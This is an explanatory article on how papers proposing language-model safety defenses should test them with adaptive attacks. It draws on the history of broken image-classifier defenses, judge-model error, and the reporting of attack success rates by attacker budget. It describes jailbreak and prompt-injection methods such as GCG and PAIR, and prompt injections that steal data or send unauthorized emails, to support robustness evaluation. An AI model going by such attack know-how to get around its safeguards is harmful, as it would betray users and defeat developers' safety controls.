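# Adaptive-attack requirements for papers on language-model safety defenses

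## What an adaptive attack is and why reported robustness depends on it

A large language model learns to produce text by training on existing text. Without further training, it will answer a harmful request about as readily as a harmless one. Developers therefore add safety training, which is meant to make the model refuse harmful requests and ignore malicious instructions. Safety training works on most ordinary requests but fails on some that people have written to get around it. Many papers propose ways to reduce these failures, including more training, filters on the model's input or output, and protective instructions added to the text the model receives. A defense paper is one that proposes such a method and claims that it is robust.

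Suppose a research group adds its own defense to a safety-trained model and tests it on 100 harmful requests, such as a request for a phishing email. The group wraps each request in wording that got past earlier models, and has a second model, the judge model, decide whether each response complied. The judge model classifies three responses as compliant. The abstract of the group's paper gives an attack success rate of 3%, and a reader in a hurry concludes that the method stops nearly all misuse.

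*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) provides one such list, with 100 harmful requests in ten categories, a little over half of them new and the rest from older collections. It pairs each with a harmless request on the same topic to expose defenses that simply refuse everything. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name "attack success rate" is slightly misleading, because the figure usually measures the share of harmful goals that an attacker reached, however many attacks that took.

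### Who the attacker is and what the attacker can do

A jailbreak is an input a user writes to get a model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse. Chao and colleagues define jailbreaking as a search for any input, of any length, that elicits a response the judge rates as meeting a given harmful goal. In a prompt injection, an attacker, usually someone other than the user, hides instructions in material the model will process, such as a web page or an email, to turn the model against the user. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) lists stealing private data and sending unauthorized emails as typical aims.

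A claim of robustness needs a threat model, which specifies who the attacker is, what the attacker wants, knows and can access, and what counts as success. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defense itself, because without one, either no experiment could contradict the robustness claim or almost any experiment could. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the taxonomy of the US standards agency NIST, similarly classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities, access and knowledge.

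For language models, Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access:

- **White-box.** The attacker has the model's weights, can watch its internal states, and can calculate how a change in the input would change any of them.
- **Black-box with scores.** The attacker can only send inputs, but sees the probabilities the model assigns to possible outputs as well as the output itself.
- **Black-box with text only.** The attacker sends inputs and reads the replies, as a customer of a commercial chatbot does.

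The attacker budget is what the attacker may spend in queries, attempts, computing time, money or expert hours. Budgets vary widely. On the public leaderboard that Chao and colleagues set up in 2024, the average number of queries listed for attacks on one defended model ranged from 25 to 12.8 million. Researchers don't fully agree on whether a threat model should cap the budget. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, call an artificial cap meaningless because a defense that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, instead count effort as one of an attacker's capabilities because real attacks require resources. On either view, a success rate is hard to interpret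 if the budget isn't reported.

### Static, generic and adaptive tests

The imaginary research group used a static test set, a fixed collection of attack prompts written before the defense existed. Such sets take little effort to use, and anyone can rerun them, but the prompts aren't adapted to the defense. The group may also have trained its method on the same prompts or similar ones, in which case a low attack success rate mainly shows that the model has learned those prompts.

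A generic automated attack is a published attack algorithm that researchers run against a defense without adapting it. One well-known example, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), searches by trial for a string of text to append to a request. GCG searches extensively. Nasr and colleagues note that it takes 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 each) to find one short string. But its inventors tuned it on the models and defenses that existed at the time. Carlini and colleagues, writing about image classifiers, warned that an existing attack on its default settings has a good chance of working poorly, or failing outright, against a new defense. An automated search needs some signal that it is getting closer to success, and a defense can scramble that signal without fixing the underlying weakness.

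An adaptive attack is designed or tuned with knowledge of the particular defense. Athalye and colleagues add that the attacker starts work after the defenders have completely specified their method, and that only the threat model limits what the attacker may try. If the defenders then change the method, the attack has to account for the new version. Athalye and colleagues compare this to testing an ordinary model on held-out data once training is over. By the same reasoning, an attack that the defenders used while building their defense can't also serve as the final test. An attack adapted to a different defense can't serve as the final test either, but Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) found in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that papers often reused such attacks and called the evaluation adaptive.

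The word "adaptive" is also used more loosely, which causes confusion, for attack programs that use a second language model to write a prompt, read the reply and revise the prompt. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) chooses this type of attacker because it can learn from the replies where a defense holds and where it fails. That is an advantage over a fixed prompt, but the program is still a generic attack if researchers run it without adapting it to the defense they are testing.

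*AlcaTRAz*, a defense paper from September 2026, describes a method that uses a rule to rewrite the user's prompt before it reaches the model. The paper distinguishes three attackers: one unaware of any defense, one who knows that some defense exists, and one who knows the exact rule and can search against it. Its experiments use fixed attacks, so they measure robustness against the unaware attacker, and the paper disclaims robustness against the attacker who knows the rule. This makes its claim unusually clear, but small. Carlini and colleagues call resistance to an attacker who doesn't know about the defense an "absolute bare-minimum".

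### Why the measured rate is a lower bound

The case for adaptive attacks rests on a short piece of logic. Let N be the number of harmful requests and A the set of attacks that the researchers tried. Say that A breaks a request if at least one attack in A gets the model to comply with it. The measured attack success rate is then

R(A) = (number of requests that A breaks) / N.

Let R(A) be the fraction of requests on which at least one attack in A, the set the researchers tried, succeeds. Adding attacks to A can raise this rate but never lower it. If A* is the set of all attacks that the threat model permits, then A* contains A, so R(A) ≤ R(A*). The measured rate is therefore a lower bound on R(A*), which readers care about because it is the rate the best possible attacker would achieve.

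Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, made the argument for image classifiers and explained how this measurement differs from an ordinary error rate. An error rate estimated from a random sample is too high about as often as it is too low, and a larger sample makes the estimate more accurate. A defense's success rate against one chosen attack can err only by making the defense look stronger than it is, and sending more requests of the same sort does not correct the error. They used the term "obscurity" for the weaknesses that the attack fails to find.

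Suppose the static test set succeeds on 3 of the 100 requests. The group then runs a generic attack, which succeeds on 12, including those 3. Finally, somebody who has studied the defense builds an attack for it that succeeds on 90, including the earlier 12. The model and the defense are the same in all three tests.

| Attacks tried | Requests broken | Claim the paper could print | Where the best attacker's rate could lie |
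|---|---|---|---|
| Static test set | 3 of 100 | "Attack success rate of 3%" | 3% to 100% |
| Static set and generic attack | 12 of 100 | "Attack success rate of 12%" | 12% to 100% |
| Both of these and a tailored attack | 90 of 100 | "Attack success rate of 90%" | 90% to 100% |

Each of the three claims is accurate as long as it names the attacks behind its number. An abstract that omits them and says the defense resists 97% of harmful requests is misleading, because the tailored attack succeeds on 87 of every 97 requests counted as resisted. As the last column shows, an attack success rate of 90% nearly settles whether the defense is robust, while a rate of 3% leaves that question almost entirely open. Gaps as large as the one between the top and bottom rows occur in practice. Nasr and colleagues broke most of 12 published defenses with success rates above 90%, although the majority of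 the original papers had reported rates near zero.

In the example, each set of broken requests sits inside the next. Real results overlap less neatly, so the reported figure depends on how a paper combines its attacks. If one attack breaks ten requests out of 100 and another breaks ten different ones, a paper that reports only its best attack gives a figure of 10%, although an attacker who uses both breaks 20%. Athalye and colleagues and Carlini and colleagues both recommend trying every attack on each input and counting the worst outcome. The figure also depends on how many attempts each attack gets per request, so a paper has to state that too.

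A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that no attack of a specified kind succeeds, and in principle it could give researchers an upper bound on the true attack success rate. Schwinn and colleagues explain that certificates are little help at present because the methods scaled badly even for image classifiers, and the size of language models and the complexity of natural language make certification harder still. Attacks therefore remain the main evidence, and they can only provide a lower bound.

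Even the lower bound holds only if the successes are real. When a judge model overlooks a successful attack, the measured rate falls further below the true rate and the bound still holds, but false alarms can push the measured rate above the true one. For the simple case of one response per request and a judge with constant error rates, Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected measured rate as the judge's detection rate times the true success rate, plus its false-alarm rate times the true failure rate. Chao and colleagues compared several judges with the majority vote of three experts, and GPT-4 raised false alarms on 10.0% of harmless responses and missed 9.1% of harmful ones. With those figures, an attack that truly breaks 3 requests in 100 would appear on average to break about 12, the same number that the generic attack in the example actually broke.

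Judges may do much worse than that in adversarial conditions. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked automated judges against 6,642 human-verified labels and found them, on average, only slightly better than chance. Attacks that make thousands of attempts on each request scored especially well with these judges, because each attempt is another chance for a harmless response to be labeled harmful. The requests need checking too. Chouldechova and colleagues read the political category of one published list of "harmful" requests and judged that complying would clearly violate the policy behind the list in only one case out of ten. A high attack success rate is therefore strong evidence against a defense only after someone has confirmed that the responses do harm, as Nasr and colleagues did by verifying their attacks by hand.

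### Assuming that the attacker knows the design

A test of a defense should assume that the attacker knows how the defense works. Security engineers adopted this principle long before machine learning. In the nineteenth century, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs held that a cipher should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public, and the mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened this to "the enemy knows the system". A defender might call this unfair because real attackers won't know how the defense works, but publishing a defense paper makes the design public.

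Kerckhoffs's principle permits some secrets. Carlini and colleagues require that the defender can easily replace the secret if it leaks, and that an attacker who queries the system cannot extract it. Random choices that the system makes afresh for each input meet this standard, provided the attacker knows how the system makes them. A fixed random quantity added to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output. The hidden instructions that many language-model products rely on also seem to be a poor choice of secret. Developers can rewrite them quickly, but Vassilev and colleagues list prompt extraction among the recognized attacks on generative models.

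A failed attack doesn't prove that a defense is secure, even if the attacker knew how the defense works. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a negative goal because the defender has to show that no attack works, and for a language model the candidates include every possible text, which is too many to try. An evaluation can at most "*fail to prove that the defense is broken*", as Nasr and colleagues put it. To judge how much evidence such a failure provides, Uesato and colleagues propose asking whether the test would have found weaknesses if the model had any. A list of old prompts usually wouldn't find them, but a skilled attacker who has read the code and spent weeks on the problem may well, so that attacker's failure is some evidence that the defense works.

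Most of the standards proposed for defense papers ask authors to attack their own method with attacks built for it, to state what resources those attackers could use, and to have people as well as programs try to break it. They also ask for the model's weights, or an endpoint (a running service that outsiders can query), so that others can keep trying to break the defense after publication.

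## What image-classifier research came to require

The demand for adaptive attacks grew out of research on adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a classifier (a model that assigns images to categories) gets them wrong. Much of this research uses a simple threat model in which the attacker has white-box access and may change each pixel by no more than a set amount. On a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white, the usual limit is 0.3 for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 8/255 (about 0.03) for CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten categories. People still see the same digit or object in the altered images.

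Image-classifier researchers report robust accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly under attack. A weak attack makes this figure too high, just as it makes an attack success rate too low.

Most strong attacks on classifiers follow a gradient. The attacker chooses a loss function, a number that rises as the classifier gets closer to a mistake, and calculates its gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would move that number. The most popular method, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeats one step many times:

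new image = P(current image + step size × gradient direction)

Here P takes any pixel that has changed by more than the limit and brings it back within the limit. A defense can stop PGD just by making the gradient useless, which researchers call gradient masking. The adversarial examples still exist, and an attacker can find them by searching in another way.

### The re-tests of 2017 and 2018

Early attempts to make classifiers label adversarial examples correctly had mostly failed by 2017, so some researchers tried to detect and reject such images instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) re-tested ten detectors from the first seven papers to propose them. They considered three kinds of attacker: one who doesn't know the detector exists, one who knows everything about it, and one who knows its design but not its trained parameters.

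Six of the ten detectors were much less effective than their papers had reported, even against an attacker unaware of the detector, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger general attack. Attacks built for each detector did more damage. Against them, five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data such as MNIST.

One detector, a classifier with an extra category for adversarial images, caught 98.5% of the adversarial digits that the unaware attacker produced. When the attacker targeted the complete system, every attack succeeded, with alterations only about 10% larger than those needed against an undefended classifier. Later papers cited this re-test as a precedent for testing against the unaware attacker alone, and Carlini and Wagner came to regret not warning against that practice.

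Another detector ran the classifier repeatedly with random parts switched off and flagged any image on which the answers varied. Carlini and Wagner's first tailored attack failed, as the detector still caught 60% of the images. If they had stopped there, they would have reported a partly successful defense. Instead, they found that their loss function was unsuitable and replaced it, and the new attack succeeded 98% of the time on MNIST. They still considered this the only detector of the ten that they hadn't completely broken, because the alterations on CIFAR-10 had to be about five times larger than before, though still invisible.

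A year later, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* re-tested nine defenses accepted for the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. All nine claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on gradients that were missing, random or numerically useless. Athalye and colleagues broke six of those seven completely and one partially, using the threat model each paper had stated.

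Some of the original papers already contained evidence of problems. One defense converted each pixel into a string of on-off values, and its paper reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a white-box attack. Yet images made to fool a different model, normally a weaker attack, had reduced its accuracy to 67%. The re-test cut it to 30%. Another paper ruled out a broader attack on its randomized defense as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues ran such an attack, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero.

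The two defenses whose claims survived both used adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial examples during training and teach the classifier to label them correctly. The better known, by Madry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Several of the broken defenses had claimed far higher accuracy, so ranking the papers by their reported numbers would have put one of the few sound methods near the bottom. The developers of the on-off encoding had combined it with adversarial training, but they trained against a weak attack, and the combination was less robust than adversarial training alone.

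### The 2019 checklist

Carlini and colleagues turned this experience into a checklist in 2019. They included each item because it would have revealed the flaw in several broken evaluations they knew of. They also warned that the items were "neither necessary nor sufficient". A useless defense could pass them all, and adversarial training, one of the strongest defenses known, failed at least one.

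The first requirement is a precise threat model, which constrains critics as well as authors. If a paper claims robustness to changes up to a certain size, someone who fools the classifier with larger changes has learned something useful but hasn't broken the defense.

The next item on the checklist is adaptive attacks on the complete defense, with a loss function chosen to suit it. A model trained against the same attack used to test it may have learned to mask its gradients from that attack. The checklist also discourages long tables of nearly identical attacks. If the gradient is useless, ten variants of PGD will all fail for the same reason and provide little more information than one.

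Authors should release their code and the exact trained model they evaluated, because few people will check a result without them. Seven of the ten detectors in the 2017 re-test had no public code, even after Carlini and Wagner asked for it, and the 2018 team spent five times as long rebuilding defenses as attacking them. Code also specifies every detail of a method, which a short paper can't do.

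The checklist also includes reporting accuracy on ordinary images, because a detector could stop every attack by rejecting every image. Carlini and Wagner had suggested that detector evaluations report at least the share of adversarial images caught when the detector wrongly rejects 1% of ordinary ones.

Several further items are sanity checks on the attack. They compare its results with something that has to be true of any competent attack:

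- **Unlimited changes should bring accuracy to zero.** An attacker who may change pixels freely can replace a picture of a 7 with a picture of a 1. Any accuracy that remains is the attack's fault.
- **A higher limit should never reduce the success rate.** Every alteration that a low limit permits, a higher one permits as well.
- **Attacks with more information or more steps should do better.** White-box attacks should beat black-box attacks, and repeated steps should beat a single step. When they don't, the gradient is probably misleading.
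- **Doubling the number of steps should change little.** If it finds many more adversarial examples, the original attack stopped too early. Carlini and colleagues could think of few realistic attackers who can afford 100 steps but not 1,000.

Simple arithmetic can sometimes show that a reported accuracy is wrong, even when the attacker's changes are limited. If each pixel may move by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform gray. The classifier must then give the same answer every time, which is right for about one image in ten if there are ten equally common categories. Any reported accuracy much above 10% at that limit is therefore a mistake.

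The sanity checks are valuable because a reader can often apply them to a paper's own figures without building a better attack. If an attack fails a check, it was faulty, but an attack can pass every check and still be too weak.

Two other items help authors check their own attacks. Authors whose defense uses randomness should fix the random choices and attack again. If the attack still fails, something other than randomness is stopping it. Authors who invent a new attack should first try it on a model they know is vulnerable.

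### Thirteen defenses that had tried adaptive attacks

By 2020, authors had largely accepted that they should attack their own defenses. Tramèr and colleagues put the share of defenses tested with adaptive attacks at close to zero in the 2017 re-test, one third in the 2018 re-test, and nearly all in their own. Code had also become easier to get, and they obtained it for all thirteen defenses they studied, then broke every defense.

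| Re-test | Defenses | Originally tested with adaptive attacks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, 2017 | Ten detectors from seven papers | Almost none | Attackers could evade all ten; two added robustness only on simple data |
| Athalye and colleagues, 2018 | Nine defenses from ICLR 2018 | About a third | Six broken completely, one partially; two held |
| Tramèr and colleagues, 2020 | Thirteen defenses from three leading conferences | Nearly all | All thirteen much weaker than reported |

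Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defenses to illustrate different ideas and left out near-duplicates. Because the sample wasn't random, the result doesn't mean that every defense of the period would have failed. But they chose the defenses before they knew the outcomes and reported every case. They also contacted the teams that built the defenses, and twelve of the thirteen replied and confirmed that the attacks worked.

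This time authors had run tests, but some reused attacks built for earlier defenses and gave up too soon. One paper's defense deliberately destroyed the model's gradients. Combined with adversarial training, it had a reported accuracy of 50.0% after attacks of 20 to 40 steps. An attack that averaged over the erratic gradients reduced accuracy to 0.16%.

Other adaptive attacks optimized the wrong objective. One defense used a separate detector for each category, and its developers wrote an attack that tried to fool all the detectors at once, although a real attacker needs to fool only one. Tramèr and colleagues at first expected this defense to hold because the paper seemed to have done everything right, but their attack, which used a better objective, reduced the accuracy of one version from 55% to 37% and another from 30% to 11%.

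In one case, Tramèr and colleagues found an operation missing from a paper's PGD code. They found the error after noticing that the paper reported attack success rates of 8.5% with one standard loss function and over 32% with another, when the two usually give results within a few points of each other. Their own attack reduced the defense's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to zero without triggering the detector.

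These attacks required no new techniques and were generally simpler than those in the original papers. A complicated attack can fail in more places, and its failure is harder to diagnose. Defenders could therefore have found these weaknesses themselves with published methods. But they have little incentive to keep looking, because each failed attack makes their paper look better, and readers can't tell from the phrase "we tried an adaptive attack" how hard they tried.

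### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, drew another conclusion from the same record. They observed that even authors who tried to follow the 2019 guidelines could end up with a bad evaluation, and blamed the lack of a procedure that works without fresh tuning for each defense. Their answer, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds:

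- **Auto-PGD with the usual loss function** is a version of PGD that shortens its own steps when it stops making progress.
- **Auto-PGD with a new loss function** aims at nine wrong categories in turn.
- **FAB** looks for the smallest alteration that changes the classifier's answer.
- **Square Attack** is a black-box random search that makes up to 5,000 queries and uses no gradients.

The new loss function fixes a specific weakness. The usual one, cross-entropy, is −log p, where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct category. Its gradient shrinks toward zero as p approaches 1. If a developer multiplies all of a classifier's internal scores by 1,000, every decision stays the same, but p gets so close to 1 that the computer may round the gradient to zero, and PGD has nothing to follow. Croce and Hein's alternative uses a ratio of scores:

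loss = −(score of correct category − best score among the others) / (highest score − third-highest score)

Multiplying all the scores by the same number leaves this ratio unchanged. One CIFAR-10 model had 89.48% accuracy against Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and 0% with the new loss.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models that involved no randomness. It found lower accuracy than the original papers had reported for 48 of them, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and more than 30 in eight. On the remaining model, it came within 0.03 points of the reported figure, which the developers had obtained with an attack that needed far more computation. A modified version also found lower accuracy on all nine randomized models tested. AutoAttack isn't tailored to individual defenses, so these large corrections suggest that many authors hadn't run even a good generic test. Croce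 and Hein recommended it as a minimum test for new defenses.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard built on AutoAttack. A verified entry requires a published paper and access to the trained model for the organizers, who run the evaluation themselves. They exclude three kinds of defense because AutoAttack can't test them reliably. The first is classifiers whose gradients are zero, since most of AutoAttack's attacks rely on gradients. The second is randomized classifiers, which may change their answer from one run to the next and so make an attack's progress hard to measure. The third is classifiers that solve an optimization problem for each input, because calculating their gradients takes a great deal of computation or is impractical.

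The exclusions leave out some legitimate defenses, and Croce and colleagues acknowledge that randomness can improve robustness. They chose a narrower leaderboard with reliable scores over an open one that might badly overstate the robustness of some defenses. An earlier site, RobustML, had accepted any defense and relied on volunteers to submit attacks, but too few did.

AutoAttack can still miss weaknesses in the models that RobustBench accepts. One paper reported 52.4% accuracy for its model, but AutoAttack lowered that to 18.50%. Croce and colleagues noticed that the black-box Square Attack did much better than the gradient attacks, a warning sign listed in the 2019 checklist. They ran Square Attack again from 30 starting points instead of one, and accuracy fell to 7.40%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by over 0.2 points more than the gradient attacks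 do. When that happens, RobustBench's organizers try adaptive attacks and invite others to do the same.

Tramèr and colleagues regard AutoAttack as a strong generic test, but not a substitute for an adaptive one. AutoAttack had been run on four of the thirteen defenses they studied, and on two of these it succeeded only partially where their own attacks succeeded completely. It also can't be applied directly to detectors. More generally, they object that for any given attack, someone can build a weak defense that happens to stop it. Once everyone knows the standard attack, authors may tailor their defenses to it, even without meaning to. Tramèr and colleagues recommend that papers focus on adaptive attacks and move the others to an appendix.

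In practice the two camps are fairly close, since Croce and colleagues also ask for adaptive attacks on top of AutoAttack. They differ over what to do when nobody has the time or skill to build one. A fixed program at least gives comparable numbers, and defenders would find it hard to run half-heartedly. Neither tool carries over directly to language models, because they take in discrete pieces of text rather than pixel values that an attacker can change slightly.

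### Whether the norm worked

Reliable testing let researchers see which methods were improving. Croce and Hein measured 44.04% robust accuracy for the CIFAR-10 model of Madry and colleagues. By 2021, the best entry on RobustBench had reached 66.56% at the same perturbation limit. The leading entries still used adversarial training, with improvements such as more training data and averaging of model weights. The gain of over 22 points in about three years is smaller than what some papers claimed for defenses that were later broken, but it is much more likely to be real.

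*A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) credits the high bar for adaptive attacks with greatly reducing the number of low-quality defenses that gain attention, though this is an informed opinion rather than a measurement.

Better testing did not produce a solution. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025) notes that after some 9,000 papers, researchers still had no satisfactory long-term defense for image classifiers. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a continuing cycle in which researchers propose defenses and adaptive attacks break them. Adversarial training still holds up, but it scales poorly to large models, protects mainly against the kind of image change used in training, and lowers accuracy on ordinary images. This doesn't count against the testing norm, because its purpose is to show whether a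 defense works, and lenient tests would have made many more defenses appear to work.

More seriously, prominent conferences kept accepting papers that fail the simplest checks. In 2024, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted a defense called Sabre. Carlini (2024) points out in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* that the paper reported over 60% accuracy on MNIST when an attacker could change each pixel by 0.5. Such an attacker can turn every image uniform gray, which makes accuracy above 10% impossible. The paper also reported higher accuracy under attack (94%) than without one (83%). Sabre's developers explained that the defense removes noise from images. Carlini replied that, in that case, leaving the images unchanged would have been a stronger attack than the ones in the paper.

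The cause was a bug in the evaluation code. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, describes what followed:

1. Carlini corrected one line of the original code, and robust accuracy fell to 0%.
2. The developers added a component that the paper had not described. Carlini changed one more line, and accuracy fell below that of an undefended baseline.
3. They released another version with further changes. Carlini disabled one line during the attack, and accuracy was again 0%.
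4. They undid many of the changes and added new components. Carlini broke this version by putting a minus sign in front of one of the attack's settings.

The developers said that their first code release had been incomplete and that the missing details weren't fundamental to the method. Carlini objected that if the new component was needed for security, the paper should have described it, and if it wasn't, the defense was insecure without it. This is Carlini's account of the dispute, but readers can check the main point themselves because the impossible accuracy figure was in the published paper.

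Sabre was not an isolated case. A paper at the same conference in 2023 reported that attackers succeeded only about 30% of the time when they could change each pixel by 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even a change of 1 lets an attacker replace any image with any other. Carlini concluded that the reviewers either lacked the knowledge to assess these papers or were too overworked to use it.

The norm helped in the Sabre case, because public code let an outsider find the bug and fix it in one line. But the checklist had been available for five years, and any reviewer who applied its gray-image argument would have seen the problem. Checking after publication depended on a few volunteers. In 2019 Carlini and colleagues estimated that only one paper re-tested existing defenses for every ten that proposed new ones. By 2024 Carlini, who had broken more than 30 published defenses, was offering to buy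 dinner for whoever first broke the next one published at a top security conference.

Some recent papers apply the checks well. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of adversarial attacks on the machine reading of ballots, let attackers change pixels over their whole range. Accuracy should have dropped to zero, but one classifier kept 16% against one of the attacks. The researchers treated this as a sign of gradient masking rather than robustness and tried to improve their attack. *Keep It Real* (2025) uses several adaptive attacks to test defenses that compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it. One compression model's apparent robustness came from masked gradients. Models that produced more realistic reconstructions lost only a little accuracy, though the paper also reports signs of masking in them when attackers could make larger changes.

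AutoAttack also remains in common use. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) calls it a popular benchmark that emerged in response to the 2019 checklist, and runs it on 1,024 images for each model. AutoAttack meets the checklist's recommendations to use varied attacks and to check that they have run long enough, but not its recommendation to adapt attacks to the defense. That is a small limitation in a privacy study that needs to compare robustness across models, but a paper proposing a new defense would also need an adaptive attack.

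## The requirements proposed for language-model defense papers

Most researchers who built defenses for language models didn't adopt the testing habits that image-classifier researchers had taken years to learn. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues judged the testing in language-model defense papers to be worse than in image-classifier papers a decade earlier, because authors tested against old prompts or ran published attacks without changing them. In 2025 and 2026, several groups wrote down what a convincing test should include.

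Nasr and colleagues broke 12 defenses and concluded that small static test sets mislead, automated attacks help but can't establish robustness, people still find attacks that programs miss, and judge models are unreliable. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on noise and inconsistency, which can make it impossible to tell whether one method is better than another. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) surveys 373 studies and lists the columns that a defense's results table should have.

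The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, wrote its guidance for companies that deploy models rather than for researchers writing papers. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* condenses its February 2025 *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* into five steps. A developer states what its safeguards must achieve, describes them, documents evidence that they work, plans regular reassessment, and then decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient.

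| Requirement | Nasr and colleagues | Beyer and colleagues | Ulurmak and Kurban | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated threat model | Yes, with attackers who know the defense | In part: exact model settings | Yes | Yes, with the expected attackers and any assumptions |
| Attack built against the defense | Yes | Not among the recommendations | Yes, plus attacks not used in development | Optional: red-teaming is one kind of evidence |
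| Results by attacker budget | Wants a large budget with no artificial limit | Yes, at equal effort or equal success | Yes, at several budgets chosen beforehand | Not among the five steps |
| Attempt by hand | Yes | No | Not specifically | Optional, as part of red-teaming |
| Defense others can query | Yes, with code | No | No, but the exact model version | Third parties gather or assess the evidence |
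| Checked judge model | Yes | Yes, with several judges and about 100 replies read by hand | Yes | Not among the five steps |
| Usefulness and over-refusal | Measured, but not among the four lessons | Yes | Yes, plus delay and computing cost | Not among the five steps |

### Naming the attacker and the system

AISI suggests that developers start from their own usage policies. For example, a rule against using the model for cyberattacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent such use. The developer then states which attackers it has in mind and what it assumes about them.

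Researchers who propose a defense can do the same. For example, the imaginary research group that reported a 3% attack success rate might claim that its model will refuse all 100 requests on its list when the user sees only the text of the replies, even if that user has read the paper and can send 1,000 messages per request. The group then can't respond to a successful attack within those limits by saying it never meant to stop that attacker.

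Ulurmak and Kurban count six things that a reader needs to know before interpreting a success rate:

- which behavior counts as harmful
- what access the attacker has
- how many attempts the attacker gets, and when the test stops
- how the judge scores refusals and partial answers
- what the defense costs ordinary users
- which version of the model ran, and with what settings.

If two papers differ on any of these, their success rates may measure different things.

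Settings can change results as much as a defense does. Beyer and colleagues ran the generic attack GCG on one open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with no defense, in several setups that a careful researcher might choose. The setups differed in details such as the layout of the text around the user's message and the numerical precision of the model's weights. Success rates ranged from 71% to 85%, and fell to 47% when the researchers left out the standing instructions that normally precede a conversation. Authors who test their defended model in one setup and copy the undefended figure from a paper that used another could therefore report an improvement of 14 or even 38 points that their method did not cause.

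### Building an attack for the defense

Nasr and colleagues want authors to design attacks that counter each specific defense, and to put considerable resources into them. This prevents authors from mistaking a defense's familiarity with old attacks for robustness. A model that handles only familiar cases is still somewhat useful in most uses of machine learning, but it may be useless in security, because attackers will choose inputs it hasn't learned to handle.

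Beyer and colleagues give an example of how narrow such learning can be. The developers of the model R2D2 trained it to resist GCG, an attack that tries to make a model begin its reply with a particular phrase. R2D2 was fairly resistant to other attacks that aimed for the same phrases, but it remained susceptible to PAIR, a generic attack that uses a second language model to rewrite the request and depends much less on a fixed phrase. Testing R2D2 against several relatives of GCG would have revealed little more about it than testing against one, as with ten variants of PGD.

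Ulurmak and Kurban ask for two kinds of attack. Existing attacks that the developers held back during training show whether the defense generalizes to other known attacks. A new attack on the finished defense shows whether the defense has merely moved the weakness elsewhere. They also want a table column that says whether each attack was adapted to the defense. Authors could meet this last requirement without adapting any attacks, but readers would see that they hadn't.

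An author doesn't need to run every type of attack. Nasr and colleagues argue that one successful adaptive attack is enough to show that a defense isn't robust, and for each of the 12 defenses they tested, they chose the attack methods they thought most likely to work. They also warn against treating their own attacks as the new benchmark for defenses to beat.

### Reporting success at several budgets

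A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so a prompt that fails once may succeed on another try. Many papers avoid the randomness by making the model always choose the most probable next word. Beyer and colleagues object that commercial chatbots don't work this way, and that a model may seem safe in such a test but still produce harmful replies in a significant share of ordinary conversations.

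Suppose a tester makes m attempts on one harmful request and k of them succeed. The tester wants to know how often an attacker with a smaller budget of n attempts would have succeeded. Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues use a standard formula for this in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026):

expected success rate within n attempts = 1 − C(m − k, n) / C(m, n)

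Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The attacker's n attempts could be any of C(m, n) selections from the tester's attempts. C(m − k, n) of those selections contain only failures, so the fraction is the chance that all n attempts fail. Averaging the result over all requests gives the expected attack success rate for the whole test.

With m = 100 and k = 2, the chance that ten attempts all fail is (90 × 89) / (100 × 99), or about 81%, so the attacker succeeds about 19% of the time. The next table adds a second case, in which one of the two successes is a false alarm by the judge.

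| Attempts allowed | Two successes in 100 | One success in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1% |
| 10 | 19% | 10% |
| 50 | 75% | 50% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% |

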